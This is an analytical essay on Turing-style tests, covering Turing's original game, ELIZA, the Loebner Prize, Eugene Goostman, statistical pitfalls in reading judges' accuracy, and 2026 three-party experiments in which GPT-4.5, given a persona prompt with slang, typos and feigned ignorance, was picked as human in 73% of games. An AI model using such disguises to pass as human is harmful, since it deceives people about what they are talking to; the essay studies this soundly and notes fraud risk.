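# Turing-style tests in which judges pick out the AI, and what their accuracy shows

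## How the test works and which versions are in use

In a Turing-style test, a judge exchanges typed messages with hidden partners, or reads finished conversations, and then says which partner is the AI. The judge, whom many papers call the "interrogator", is usually a person but can be a program. The hidden partners, called witnesses, can be people or machines. The main result is accuracy, the share of decisions in which the judge identifies the partners correctly. With two possible answers, guessing gives an accuracy of 50%, called the chance level. When accuracy is near that level, experimenters often report that the machine is humanlike or has "passed the Turing test".

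The conclusions a Turing-style test can support depend on who was talking, for how long, what the judge knew beforehand and what the organisers counted as a pass. These conditions have varied widely, partly because Alan Turing left many of them open when he proposed the test.

### Turing's game

Alan Turing proposed the test in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), starting from a game with no machine in it. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit out of sight of a judge (C), who knows them only as X and Y. The judge questions both and must then say which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to make the judge answer wrongly, while the woman tries to help the judge. Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth. She can insist that she is the real woman, but this doesn't help because the man can type the same thing.

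The rooms communicate only in writing, ideally by teleprinter, so that the judge can't hear voices. Text also hides physical appearance, and Turing saw no point in giving a thinking machine artificial flesh. The judge can still ask about almost any subject, and Turing's sample questions include requests for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move. The answer to the sum comes after a pause of about 30 seconds and is wrong by 100, an example of the human mistakes a machine would have to imitate.

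Turing then put a machine in the man's place. Some readers think this means the machine must impersonate a woman. The philosopher Jack Copeland, in his introduction to a reprint of Turing's paper, thinks this unlikely. He points out that a man plays part B later in the same paper, and that Turing spoke of the machine pretending to be a man in a 1952 radio discussion. Modern versions generally adopt Copeland's reading and set a machine against a person of either sex.

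That radio discussion also includes a second design, in which each member of a jury questions one hidden partner, who may be a person or a machine. To pass, the machine must convince a considerable portion of the jurors that it is a person. The jurors should not be experts on machines. They may ask anything, and the machine may use "all sorts of tricks", as Diane Proudfoot recounts in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*.

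### The criterion and the forecast

Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with the question of whether a judge would go wrong as often when a machine plays part A as when a man does. The benchmark is the judges' error rate in the man-woman game rather than a fixed percentage, so someone has to run that game to measure it. If judges caught the man 80% of the time, a machine they also caught 80% of the time would have done as well as he did.

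Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, found no earlier experiment that followed Turing's instructions, and ran both the man-woman game and the machine game themselves at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. Judges in the man-woman game were right in 16 of 37 games, or 43% (95% confidence interval 28% to 59%), which is compatible with guessing. In this sample, Turing's criterion is therefore nearly the same as a 50% benchmark, although 37 games at one university cannot establish how accurate judges would be with other players. Temtsin and colleagues still recommend including the man-woman game because it is closer to what Turing asked for.

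Later in his paper, where he turns to objections, Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers with a storage capacity of about 10<sup>9</sup> binary digits (some 125 megabytes) would play so well that an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. Kabbach (2025), in *Normality and the Turing Test*, reads the "average" judge as a statistical abstraction, the mean of many people's verdicts. This seems right. Accuracy figures in general, too, describe a pool of judges over many games, and some of those judges may be much better than the figure suggests.

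The popular "30% pass mark" comes from restating this forecast in terms of errors. If judges are right no more than 70% of the time, they are wrong at least 30% of the time. Warwick and Shah (2015), in *Can machines think?*, state as a rule that a machine passes when judges fail to make the right identification in more than 30% of five-minute tests. Copeland objected, in HuffPost UK's *Why Eugene Goostman Did Not Pass the Turing Test*, that treating 30% as a pass mark confuses a prediction about the year 2000 with a criterion for passing. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber argued similarly in *No the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014) that it is much easier for a machine to hold judges to 70% accuracy than to the 50% they would get by chance.

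Copeland and Shieber have the stronger argument. Turing said in 1952 that it would be at least 100 years before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that he expected one to pass by 2000. Judges who are right seven times in ten are also clearly detecting some difference between the machine and the human.

The customary five-minute limit comes from Turing's 70% forecast. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) describes five minutes as Turing's suggested length, but he set no duration or number of rounds for the game itself, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes in its entry on the Turing test. The same entry identifies three ways of scoring the test: against the 70% forecast, against chance, and against the results of the man-woman game. The large recent experiments compare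 judges' accuracy with chance.

### ELIZA, the Loebner Prize and Eugene Goostman

People have attributed minds to very simple programs since the 1960s. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in 1965, looks for trigger words and returns the user's own sentences with the pronouns swapped. Some users thought it understood them, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* explains, impressing somewho suspects nothing differs from withstanding questions from a judge who knows that one partner is a machine. Judges at the first Loebner Prize contest, held at Boston's Computer Museum in November 1991, did know this, but the rules limited what they could ask. Shieber (1994), who served as a referee, reports in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* that every conversation had to stay on one announced topic and that judges could not use "trickery or guile". Ten judges spent about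 seven minutes with each of six programs and two people. Five of them classed the winning program, by Joseph Weintraub, as human. Its topic was "whimsical conversation", so nonsense counted as staying on the subject. Weintraub told Shieber that a judge could unmask it by typing gibberish and seeing whether the program repeated it later, but the rules forbade this. Three judges also classed a woman who knew a great deal about Shakespeare as a computer. The contest ran until 2019, with conversations of 5 to 25 minutes, and no program ever won the silver medal, which required fooling half the judges in a three-party game.

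The 2014 claim that a program named Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test rested on looser scoring. At the Royal Society in London, 30 judges each met the program once, alongside a hidden person, for five minutes. "Eugene" presented itself as a 13-year-old boy from Odessa. Twenty judges identified it as a machine and ten did not. The University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) announced this as the first pass, because 33% was above the borrowed 30% mark. The score sheet let judges call each partner human, machine or "unsure", and Warwick and Shah describe the ten as judges who could not say for certain which partner was the machine, so doubt alone could count in the program's favour. The character also helped. Vladimir Veselov, one of the developers, said that the boy's age made it "perfectly reasonable" for him not to know everything, and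 a judge who would hold an ignorant or evasive reply against an adult may well excuse it in a child with imperfect English. Thirty games are also very few, and ten successes out of thirty are compatible with a true rate from about 19% to 51%.

### Four layouts

Experiments now use four layouts. Two are live tests, in which the judge writes to the witnesses, and two are transcript tests, in which the judge only reads.

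| Layout | What the judge sees | What the judge answers | What guessing scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live three-party | Two chats at once, one with a person and one with a machine | Which witness is the human (and so which is the AI) | 50% |
| Live single-partner, also called two-party | One chat, with a witness who may be either | "Human" or "AI" | 50% by coin flip; a judge who always gives the same answer scores the share of witnesses it fits |
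| Two transcripts side by side | Two finished conversations, one with a human witness and one with a machine | Which transcript has the AI in it | 50% |
| One transcript, two speakers | One finished conversation between a person and a machine | Which speaker is the AI | 50% |

A judge's general tendency to believe that partners are human can change the score in the single-partner layout. It cannot in the other three, where the judge faces a forced choice because they know that exactly one partner is an AI and have to pick it. If a judge with a single partner says "human" 70% of the time regardless of the conversation, any machine, even ELIZA, will pass for human in 70% of its games, while the judge's accuracy over an even mix of people and machines will be 50%. A machine's pass rate therefore means little without knowing how often the same judges said "human" to real people. Turing worried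 that jurors might do the opposite and call every partner a machine, without proper consideration, to avoid the embarrassment of mistaking a machine for a person.

Another reason to prefer three parties, according to Jones and Bergen, is that the judge can compare a machine's replies with a real person's instead of relying on a mental picture of how people talk. This should make the test harder for the machine. But the judge also has to split the time between two chats, and Temtsin and colleagues point out that a five-minute limit then leaves less time with each witness than a five-minute chat with one partner. A three-party result is therefore stricter only if the judge has enough time to use the comparison.

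Judges who read transcripts cannot follow up on a suspicious answer, and they depend on whoever asked the questions and chose the conversations. In an early case, Kenneth Colby's team gave psychiatrists transcripts of dialogues with actual patients and with PARRY, a program Colby designed to talk like a paranoid patient. The psychiatrists tried to pick out the simulation and did no better than chance. Shieber relates the usual explanation that people expect a paranoid patient to change the subject and fail to answer, so the program's failures looked like symptoms.

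The reader may get two transcripts and compare how a person and a machine handled separate conversations. In the single-transcript version, the person and the machine talk to each other, so each speaker's lines depend partly on what the other has just written. Guessing scores 50% in both versions.

### One three-party round

Jones and Bergen ran their experiment online with psychology undergraduates and paid volunteers from the recruitment site Prolific. Each participant played eight rounds in random order, four as judge and four as human witness. The witnesses, who tried to convince the judge that they were human, therefore also served as judges in other rounds.

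A round begins in an online lobby, where the software pairs two participants and adds a machine witness. The judge sees a split screen that looks like a messaging app, with one chat in each half, and starts both conversations. Nobody can send two messages in a row, and no message can exceed 300 characters. The witnesses cannot see each other's chats. The software briefly delays the machine's replies, depending on the length of the messages, because an instant answer would reveal which witness is the machine. Most judges keep to small talk about the witness's day or job.

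The chat closes after five minutes, though the judge can end it sooner. Games had a median length of 4.2 minutes and 8 messages. After the chat, the judge picks the witness that seems human. There is no "unsure" button, so the judge records any doubt on a slider that runs from complete confidence in witness A, through "total guess" in the middle, to complete confidence in witness B. The judge then enters a reason in a text box. Some judges wrote that a witness "had a typo", others that they could "just tell". Judges went on to the next round without learning whether they had been right.

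Jones and Bergen calculate each machine's win rate, the share of its games in which the judge chose it as the human. Since every game has one person and one machine, the win rate and the judges' accuracy add up to 100%. They included ELIZA, which should be easy to detect, to check that judges could identify such a machine. It had a win rate of 23%, so judges facing it were right 77% of the time. A win rate of 50% means that judges choose the machine as often as the person.

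The other machines were large language models, AI systems that produce text from patterns learned in enormous amounts of writing. Such a model needs instructions to play, because without them it may admit to being an AI. The basic prompt told the model to convince the judge in a Turing test that it was human, and gave background such as the rules of the game and recent news. The persona prompt also told it to act as a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose this persona after an exploratory trial of five prompts and seven models. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 won most of its games with the persona and lost most of them without it, so a win rate reflects both the model and its prompt. The human witnesses had no script, and Jones and Bergen raise the possibility that people would have done as well as the machine if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old.

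## What the accuracy figure can prove statistically

When judges are right about half the time, they may be unable to tell the machine from the person, or the experiment may be too small to show that they can. The usual significance test can't distinguish these two cases. It assumes that judges are guessing and calculates a p-value, the probability that guessing would produce a result at least as far from 50% as the one observed. By convention, researchers report a difference when p is below 0.05. A higher p-value means that guessing could have produced the data, but so could other levels of accuracy.

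In an experiment with only ten games, judges would have to be right in at least nine to do significantly better than guessing. Judges whose true accuracy is 80% would get fewer than nine right in about 62% of such experiments, and the machine would appear to have passed.

This mistake is common well beyond Turing-style tests. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, read 599 articles that discussed a non-significant finding. They estimate that 76% to 85% of such articles treat the finding as showing no effect, and only 4% to 8% explicitly say the study may have missed a real effect.

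### A worked example: 49 wins in 108 games

In the San Diego experiments described above, student judges chose Meta's language model Llama 3.1, playing the introverted young persona, as the human in 49 of 108 games. Its win rate was 45%, so the judges' accuracy was 55%. Jones and Bergen found that the win rate was not significantly below 50%. They report a p-value of 0.08, although the one-sided value for their test statistic (z = −0.961) is 0.17, which is also not significant.

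A 95% confidence interval shows which true rates are reasonably compatible with a count. For 49 AI wins in 108 games, it runs from about 36% to 55%, so the judges' accuracy could be anywhere from 45% to 64%. An accuracy of 64% would be clearly better than chance. Even if the true accuracy were 60%, an experiment of this size would fail to find a significant difference from 50% about half the time.

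Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, recommends comparing two hypotheses by their likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other. A ratio of 8 is a common threshold for moderately strong evidence. The results of the 108 games are only 1.2 times as probable if judges are guessing as they are if judges are right 60% of the time. They are more probable if judges are right 55% of the time than if they are guessing. So this count gives almost no reason to prefer "judges can't tell" to "judges can tell a little".

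### How many games it takes to rule out 60%

To support a claim that accuracy is close to 50%, researchers can run an equivalence test. They first choose a margin, the largest difference from 50% that they would treat as negligible, such as 10 percentage points. They then run two one-sided tests, one against the hypothesis that accuracy is 60% or more and one against the hypothesis that it is 40% or less. If they can reject both, accuracy probably lies between 40% and 60%. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) gives an equivalent rule for the usual 5% threshold: the whole 90% confidence interval must fall inside the margin.

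The Llama result fails this test. Its 90% interval for the judges' accuracy runs from about 47% to 62%, so the data don't rule out 60%.

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) points out that a claim of equivalence requires a minimum sample size. If accuracy is exactly 50%, the number of games needed is roughly (1.645 × 0.5 / margin)², with the margin written as a proportion. The 1.645 comes from the 5% threshold, and 0.5 is the standard deviation of a single right-or-wrong result when both are equally likely. But judges who are purely guessing rarely score exactly 50%, so to have an 80% chance of passing the equivalence test in that case, researchers must replace 1.645 with about 2.93.

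| Accuracies to rule out | Games needed if the result is exactly 50% | Games needed for an 80% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 60% or more, 40% or less | 68 | 215 |
| 55% or more, 45% or less | 271 | 857 |
| 52% or more, 48% or less | 1,692 | 5,353 |

Halving the margin of error requires four times as many games. These figures apply to each machine separately, so a thousand games spread over six machines may still be too few to learn much about any one of them.

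A very large experiment can show that judges detect some difference between the AI and humans, even if it helps them very little. With 10,000 games, an accuracy of 51% is significantly different from 50%, but the same data easily rule out 55%.

### Separating detection from a leaning toward "human"

For single-partner tests, signal detection theory gives separate measures of how well a judge tells people from machines and how readily the judge says "human". Both measures use the hit rate (here, the share of real people the judge calls human) and the false-alarm rate (the share of machines the judge calls human).

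Each rate is first converted to a z-score, its position on a standard bell curve. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The two measures are then:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is 0 when the judge says "human" to people and machines equally often. A negative response bias means that the judge leans toward saying "human". The table gives both measures for three invented judges.

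| Judge | Calls real people human | Calls machines human | d' | c | Accuracy if half the partners are machines | Accuracy if a fifth are machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No leaning | 65% | 35% | 0.77 | 0 | 65% | 65% |
| Strong leaning, same sensitivity | 98% | 90% | 0.77 | −1.67 | 54% | 80% |
| Strong leaning, no sensitivity | 90% | 90% | 0 | −1.28 | 50% | 74% |

The first two judges are equally good at telling people from machines, but with an even mix of partners one scores 65% and the other 54%, which looks close to guessing. The third judge can't tell them apart at all but still scores 74% when most partners are human. An accuracy figure from a single-partner test is therefore hard to interpret without both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate.

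In a forced choice, the judge can't call both partners human, so a simpler formula works:

d' = √2 × z(accuracy)

The √2 arises because the judge compares two conversations. Suppose each conversation gives the judge an impression of how human the partner is, these impressions vary from game to game, and the judge picks the partner who seems more human. The difference between two impressions varies more than either impression alone, by a factor of √2. Having two conversations to compare still helps the judge. A sensitivity of 0.77 gives an unbiased judge 65% accuracy with one partner and 71% in a forced choice between two. A three-party score of 60% and a single-partner score of 60% therefore reflect different sensitivities.

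The formula assumes that the judge has no preference for one position, such as the left-hand chat or the first text, but this isn't always true. In *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026), people and language models judged two written answers to a question about a short story, one by a person and one by a model. As a judge, GPT-4 tended to pick whichever answer came first. Zhao and colleagues also calculate d' without the √2 adjustment, so readers should divide their values by √2 before comparing them with values from the formula above.

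### BEAGLE's equivalence test

*BEAGLE* (Wang, Cohn and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few papers to run an equivalence test on judges' answers. It describes a system of the same name that simulates beginners learning to program, including their mistakes and false starts. In the study, 71 judges watched animated replays of code being written, each showing a program change over roughly 25 or more snapshots. Each judge saw six replays from real students and six from BEAGLE, one at a time, and labelled each as real or AI-generated.

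The judges were right in 450 of 852 decisions, or 52.8%. Wang and colleagues report that this does not differ significantly from chance, with a p-value of 0.053. That value is one-sided, and one more correct decision would have brought it below 0.05.

The judges leaned toward answering "real" (c = −0.24), giving that answer for 62.2% of the real replays (the hit rate) and 56.6% of the AI replays (the false-alarm rate). Allowing for this leaning, they did slightly better than guessing on the AI replays. They recognised 43.4% of them, while people who guessed "real" equally often, 59.4% of the time, would recognise only 40.6%. Wang and colleagues describe the 43.4% as worse than random guessing, but that is relative to guessers who say "real" half the time.

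The judges' sensitivity (d') was 0.15, and Wang and colleagues tested whether it lay between −0.3 and 0.3. The data easily rule out a d' below −0.3, but the evidence against a d' above 0.3 is weaker (p = 0.038). Wang and colleagues conclude that the replays are "perceptually indistinguishable from the real data".

That wording is too strong. A d' of 0.3 corresponds to an accuracy of about 56% for a judge who doesn't favour either answer, so the test supports the claim that judges like these would probably be right less than about 56% of the time. The 90% interval for d' runs from just above 0 to 0.29, so a small real ability to tell them apart fits the data better than none. The judges also rated the students' replays as slightly more realistic than BEAGLE's (3.54 to 3.36 out of 5 for behaviour, and 3.49 to 3.29 for code). Even so, the test is much better evidence of similarity than a non-significant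 difference alone, because it limits how large the difference could be.

### Who chooses the margin

Wang and colleagues, who built BEAGLE, also chose its margin. They call 0.3 a negligible effect size but give no reason for the figure, and the result depends on it. With a margin of 0.25, the same data would fail the test (p = 0.11). The narrowest margin at which the data would pass is about 0.29.

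The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) requires the 95% interval to fall inside the margin, while Wang and colleagues' procedure requires only the 90% interval to do so. The 95% interval for BEAGLE reaches 0.32, which is outside the margin, so a drug with these numbers would not qualify as equivalent.

Medicine has had to deal with this problem for longer because companies gain from wide margins. EMA expects applicants to justify the margin by how much loss of benefit would be clinically acceptable. The draft says it is not good practice to define "an arbitrary achievable margin" when a trial of feasible size can't rule out a relevant difference.

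Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, likewise recommends that researchers fix the margin in advance, based on the smallest effect they care about. Sometimes they can measure this effect. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of back pain, which patients rate on a 100-millimetre scale. Patients start to say they feel slightly better, rather than the same, when their rating improves by about 9 millimetres, so a smaller difference can reasonably count as negligible.

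Turing-style tests have no agreed margin within which judges' accuracy counts as close enough to 50%, and the right margin depends on the claim. A margin of 10 points would do for someone worried about fraud, who may find 60% accuracy alarming because it means that people misidentify the machine in four games out of ten. The same margin would be far too wide for a claim that a machine is indistinguishable from a person, since judges who are right 60% of the time are distinguishing them. Turing's man-woman game could in principle supply a benchmark, but the 37 games played in Canterbury leave judges' accuracy in that game uncertain by about 15 points either way.

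Another approach is to report the tightest margin that the data support instead of choosing one. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, does this. For the 108 Llama games, that margin would be about 12 percentage points, and readers could decide whether that is small enough for their purposes. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) rightly notes that a margin derived from the data only shows which effects the data exclude, not that the remaining effects are too small to matter.

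### Repeated decisions by the same judge

The intervals and sample sizes above assume that decisions are independent, so that knowing one result doesn't help to predict another. Decisions by the same judge often break this assumption. A judge who has found a good question will probably use it again, and a judge with a mistaken theory about how machines write may be wrong every time. If ten judges play ten games each and every judge is either always right or always wrong, the hundred results amount to only ten independent observations. The margin of error is then about 31 percentage points, instead of the 10 given by the usual calculation for a hundred games.

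The number of independent decisions a test is worth is roughly its total number of decisions divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of decisions each judge makes and ρ (rho) is the correlation between two results from the same judge. With 12 decisions per judge and a correlation of only 0.05, BEAGLE's 852 decisions would be worth about 550 independent ones.

This matters for BEAGLE because it passed its equivalence test only narrowly. The standard error that Wang and colleagues use for d', 0.087, assumes 852 independent decisions. A correlation of about 0.02 between decisions by the same judge would push the p-value above 0.05, and a correlation of 0.05 would raise it to about 0.08. The actual correlation could be smaller. Each judge saw equal numbers of real and simulated replays, so differences in how readily judges say "real" largely cancel out in their scores, and only differences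 in skill would matter much.

The 108 Llama games largely avoid this problem. In the San Diego experiment, the software gave each judge one machine opponent from each of four groups. Llama with its persona was the only machine in its group, so no judge met it twice. But the human witnesses played several rounds, so one unusually convincing or unconvincing person could have affected more than one game.

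Researchers can avoid repeated decisions from the same judge by taking only one decision each, as Zhao and colleagues did with more than 3,800 people. Otherwise, they can calculate the uncertainty by resampling judges, keeping each judge's decisions together. The same applies when several judges read the same text. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, 16 people read each pair of answers, so an obvious giveaway in one pair could lead all 16 to the correct choice.

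### Accuracy far below 50%

If judges could not tell the witnesses apart, their accuracy would be close to 50% in the long run. An accuracy far below 50% therefore shows that they can distinguish the machine from the person but mistake each for the other. A judge who is right 27% of the time would be right 73% of the time if they reversed every answer.

Judges in San Diego were right 27% of the time against GPT-4.5 with its persona, which gives a d' of about −0.9 in the forced-choice formula. Against ELIZA, the same pool of judges had a d' of about 1.0. Judges thus separated GPT-4.5 from real people almost as sharply as they separated ELIZA from them, but they took GPT-4.5's difference as a sign that it was the human. They got no feedback, so they couldn't have corrected this during the experiment.

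Judges who do "no better than chance" may be doing worse than chance. Jones and Bergen's main test was one-sided and could only detect win rates below 50%, so a machine that wins 73% of its games passes it just as one that wins 50% does. They ran a separate test for win rates above 50% and describe it as statistically more robust because it doesn't depend on a null result. They are right, but that test demonstrates a difference between the machine and the people it played against. Statistics can't settle whether a machine should pass because judges identify it as human more often than they do real people, since that depends on the purpose of the test.

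### Averages that hide opposite results

A 50% average can also come from judges who aren't guessing. If half of the judges are right 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time, the overall accuracy is 50%. With enough games, an equivalence test would show that accuracy is very close to 50%, even though every judge can distinguish the machine from the person and half of them usually mislabel which is which.

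GPT-4's performance as a judge in Zhao and colleagues' experiment comes close to this. Its d' was 0.79 when the researchers asked it to pick the answer written by an AI, and −1.11 when they asked it to pick the answer written by a person. GPT-4 tended to choose the longer answer under either instruction, and the AI's answers were usually longer, so it was mostly right in the first task and mostly wrong in the second. The two values average −0.16, which might wrongly suggest that GPT-4 could barely tell the answers apart.

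Human judges can differ by group too. Student judges correctly picked out Llama with its persona in 55% of games, but judges from Prolific did so in only 35%. The gap is too large to be chance (p is about 0.002), and the combined accuracy of 44% describes neither group well.

Researchers have to look at the spread of scores to find out whether judges differ. If each judge makes 12 decisions and everyone is guessing, scores will average 6 with a standard deviation of about 1.7. If half of the judges are right 75% of the time and half 25% of the time, the average is still 6 but the standard deviation is about 3.4. One extreme score proves little. Wang and colleagues mention a participant who explained a plausible theory of how AI writes code and then scored 4 out of 12 (33%). Among 71 people who were all guessing, about 14 would score 4 or lower.

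Finding out whether particular judges are consistently right or consistently wrong requires several decisions from each judge about the same machine. Experiments that take only one decision per judge have cleaner confidence intervals, but they can't be used to find this out. The San Diego design has the same limitation for each machine.

### What a positive control proves

Even a large experiment with a well-chosen margin can mislead if the judges weren't trying. Judges who click at random will be right about 50% of the time against any machine, and adding more of them will only narrow the confidence interval around that figure.

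Drug regulators have the same worry about trials that compare two treatments. In its guidance, the American regulator, the FDA, calls a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective one "assay sensitivity", and notes that two treatments would also look similar if neither worked. The European regulator, the EMA, warns that poor sensitivity makes treatments appear more alike than they are, so carelessness helps a researcher who hopes to show equivalence, whereas it normally hinders one who hopes to find a difference. The best remedy, where ethics permit, is to add a third group of patients who receive a placebo. If the trial doesn't show a difference between the established drug and the placebo, a match between the new drug and the established one is no evidence that they are equally effective.

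In a Turing-style test, an easy-to-spot machine such as ELIZA serves as the positive control. The San Diego judges identified ELIZA with 77% accuracy, so most of them can't have been answering at random, and the chat interface must have given them enough information to catch at least one machine.

Judges who can spot ELIZA may still miss a subtler difference. Both groups usually identified ELIZA, the students with 82% accuracy and the Prolific judges with 73%. But against Llama without its persona, the students were right 74% of the time and the Prolific judges only 53%. If the experiment had included only the Prolific judges, the ELIZA result would have looked reassuring, and Llama without a persona would have seemed hard to detect, even though the students usually detected it. A better control would include machines of intermediate difficulty, so that researchers could see how small a difference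 their judges can detect.

The ELIZA result is also consistent with considerable inattention among judges. If every judge either recognized ELIZA or guessed at random, 77% accuracy would mean that 46% of them guessed. With that much guessing, a machine that attentive judges could identify 60% of the time would be identified only about 55% of the time. The real share of guessers is probably lower, because some judges gave reasons for mistaking ELIZA for the human, such as its rudeness. But any inattention moves accuracy toward 50%, and a positive control can rule out only total inattention.

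The human test of BEAGLE had no positive control. Replays from an ordinary language model could have served as one, since Wang and colleagues had given such a model one of the programming tasks with a simple prompt. It solved the task every time in about six steps, whereas BEAGLE typically took 29 steps and usually failed. Including those replays would have shown whether the 71 judges could recognise a simulated student who was much too good.

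## Live contests between a person and a machine

The main evidence that judges can't pick out a modern language model in a live three-party test comes from two five-minute experiments that Jones and Bergen published in May 2026. In the first, 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego (average age 21) took part for course credit. The second repeated it under the same rules, described earlier, with 158 paid workers from Prolific (average age 39). The median chat had eight messages, so a typical judge sent each witness only about four before deciding.

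After exclusions, Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games. They report in the text that 445 of these were from students, but the counts for the six machines add up to 447, and only 447 is consistent with the overall total. In the table, a win is a game in which the judge chose the machine as the human.

| Machine | Wins against students | Wins against Prolific workers | All wins |
|---|---|---|---|
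| GPT-4.5 with persona | 74 of 107 (69%) | 111 of 147 (76%) | 185 of 254 (73%) |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 49 of 108 (45%) | 90 of 139 (65%) | 139 of 247 (56%) |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 14 of 53 (26%) | 33 of 70 (47%) | 47 of 123 (38%) |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 18 of 65 (28%) | 32 of 76 (42%) | 50 of 141 (35%) |
| ELIZA | 11 of 60 (18%) | 20 of 73 (27%) | 31 of 133 (23%) |
| GPT-4o without persona | 9 of 54 (17%) | 18 of 71 (25%) | 27 of 125 (22%) |
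| All machines | 175 of 447 (39%) | 304 of 576 (53%) | 479 of 1,023 (47%) |

These percentages are calculated directly from the counts. Jones and Bergen report two of the combined figures slightly differently, as 36% for GPT-4.5 without the persona and 21% for GPT-4o.

Judges were right in 53% of all games, which is close to chance. They caught GPT-4o in 78% of its games but GPT-4.5 with the persona in only 27%, so overall accuracy mostly reflects which machines the organisers entered.

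The result for GPT-4.5 with the persona is the most secure. Both groups chose it over the real person significantly more often than chance, and the 95% interval for its combined win rate runs from about 67% to 78%. Llama's result is less clear. UC San Diego's press release, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, describes Llama, at 56%, as statistically indistinguishable from the people it played against. But the Prolific workers clearly chose Llama over real people, and the students' 108 games are too few to show whether they favored the people. Jones and Bergen also report a second z value for the students' games, −0.193, which doesn't match the counts.

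Jones and Bergen cite two earlier three-party tests in which judges detected older language models more than 90% of the time. Nobody can repeat the GPT-4.5 games exactly, because OpenAI has withdrawn the model. Jones and Bergen had to use GPT-5 for a later experiment with 15-minute chats, and judges still couldn't reliably identify it.

### The two prompts

Both prompts gave the rules, recent news and facts that a real participant would know, such as the payment on Prolific or the psychology courses offered at San Diego at the time. Only the persona prompt described a character, the introverted young person who uses slang. Adding this character raised GPT-4.5's win rate by 37 percentage points and Llama's by 18.

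Jones and Bergen chose the persona and the models through an exploratory trial, then registered their hypotheses and collected new games. Reporting the winning combination's score from the exploratory trial could have exaggerated the result, since the winner of any trial has probably been a bit lucky. Because the 73% comes from the new games, it is a fair estimate for GPT-4.5 with this prompt, though not for language models in general or for GPT-4.5 with other prompts.

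Jones and Bergen had used similar characters before. For *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), they tried many prompts in a public online test, and the most successful one let GPT-4 pass as human in 49.7% of its games. They adapted that prompt for *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024). In it, they told GPT-4 to act as a young person who writes very concisely, doesn't take the game too seriously, uses slang, misspells words and doesn't know too much, especially about languages and maths. They had revised the prompt repeatedly after reading transcripts and the judges' verdicts, so it included much of what they had learned about what gives a machine away.

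Press coverage has mixed up the prompts for GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4.5 fooled 73 percent of people into thinking it was human*, GPT-4.5 passed only after the researchers told it to make typos, skip punctuation and be bad at maths. The passages that the article quotes resemble the 2024 prompt for GPT-4 and do not appear in the persona prompt from the preprint of the three-party study. The two characters are similar, but "bad at maths" is not a reliable description of GPT-4.5's instructions.

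### Does the need for a persona weaken the result?

Charbel-Raphael Segerie, who assesses manipulation risks for the EU AI Office, finds the result "a bit ironic", according to The Decoder. Segerie says a system that can write pages of well-structured text in seconds has to hide this ability to pass, and concludes that the bar for seeming human was probably lower than most people expected.

A related doubt is whether GPT-4.5 deserves the credit for its disguise, since Jones and Bergen supplied it. The basic prompt told the models what the game was and what they had to achieve, but GPT-4.5 still lost about two thirds of its games with that prompt, so it evidently didn't work out a good disguise for itself.

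Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs some programming or instruction. People wrote ELIZA's rules too, and a language model with no prompt would fail for trivial reasons. They add that developers could train a model to behave the same way without a prompt, and that this would not change the conclusion. They concede that the failure without a persona is significant, because it suggests that even very capable models can't easily infer which behaviour will seem human. Ben Bergen similarly says in UC San Diego's press release that the models can appear humanlike but may lack "the ability to figure out what it would take to appear human-like".

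The reply succeeds if the question is whether people can tell that they are talking to a machine. A fraudster can write a persona prompt as easily as a researcher can, and the victim is no safer when a person, rather than the model, thought of the disguise. Turing also allowed the machine "all sorts of tricks". The need for a persona matters much more if the test is supposed to show that a model understands how people come across to one another, because the experiment tested the model together with two researchers who had spent years studying judges' mistakes.

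Jones and Bergen also respond to the objection that the persona is just a trick of grammar and vocabulary. Every game compares the machine with a person, so to win most of its games it must seem more human than the people it is compared with. They conclude that a model can't succeed through superficial tricks alone, though it may fail for superficial reasons.

This argument is weak because if judges rely on superficial signs, a witness who displays those signs can beat a real person who doesn't, and direct comparison makes the difference more obvious. The human witnesses had no reason to type like an internet-loving introvert unless they were one. Researchers could check this by giving some of them the same persona, or at least telling them which signs judges look for. If GPT-4.5's win rate then fell to 50%, its advantage over people would have come from the coaching.

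Comparing GPT-4.5 with Llama gives better evidence that the persona alone doesn't explain GPT-4.5's success. Llama played the same character but won only 56% of its games, against 73% for GPT-4.5. A gap that large would arise by chance only about once in 10,000 experiments of this size. Without the persona, the two models did about equally well. GPT-4.5 therefore gained more from the same instructions, which wouldn't happen if the persona were just a list of tricks that worked equally well for any model.

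The persona also complicates comparisons with the weaker machines. GPT-4o won 22% of its contests, but it played only with the basic prompt, so the fair comparison in San Diego is with GPT-4.5 without a persona, which won 35%. In an earlier single-partner experiment that Jones and Bergen cite, judges took GPT-4o with a persona for a human 77% of the time.

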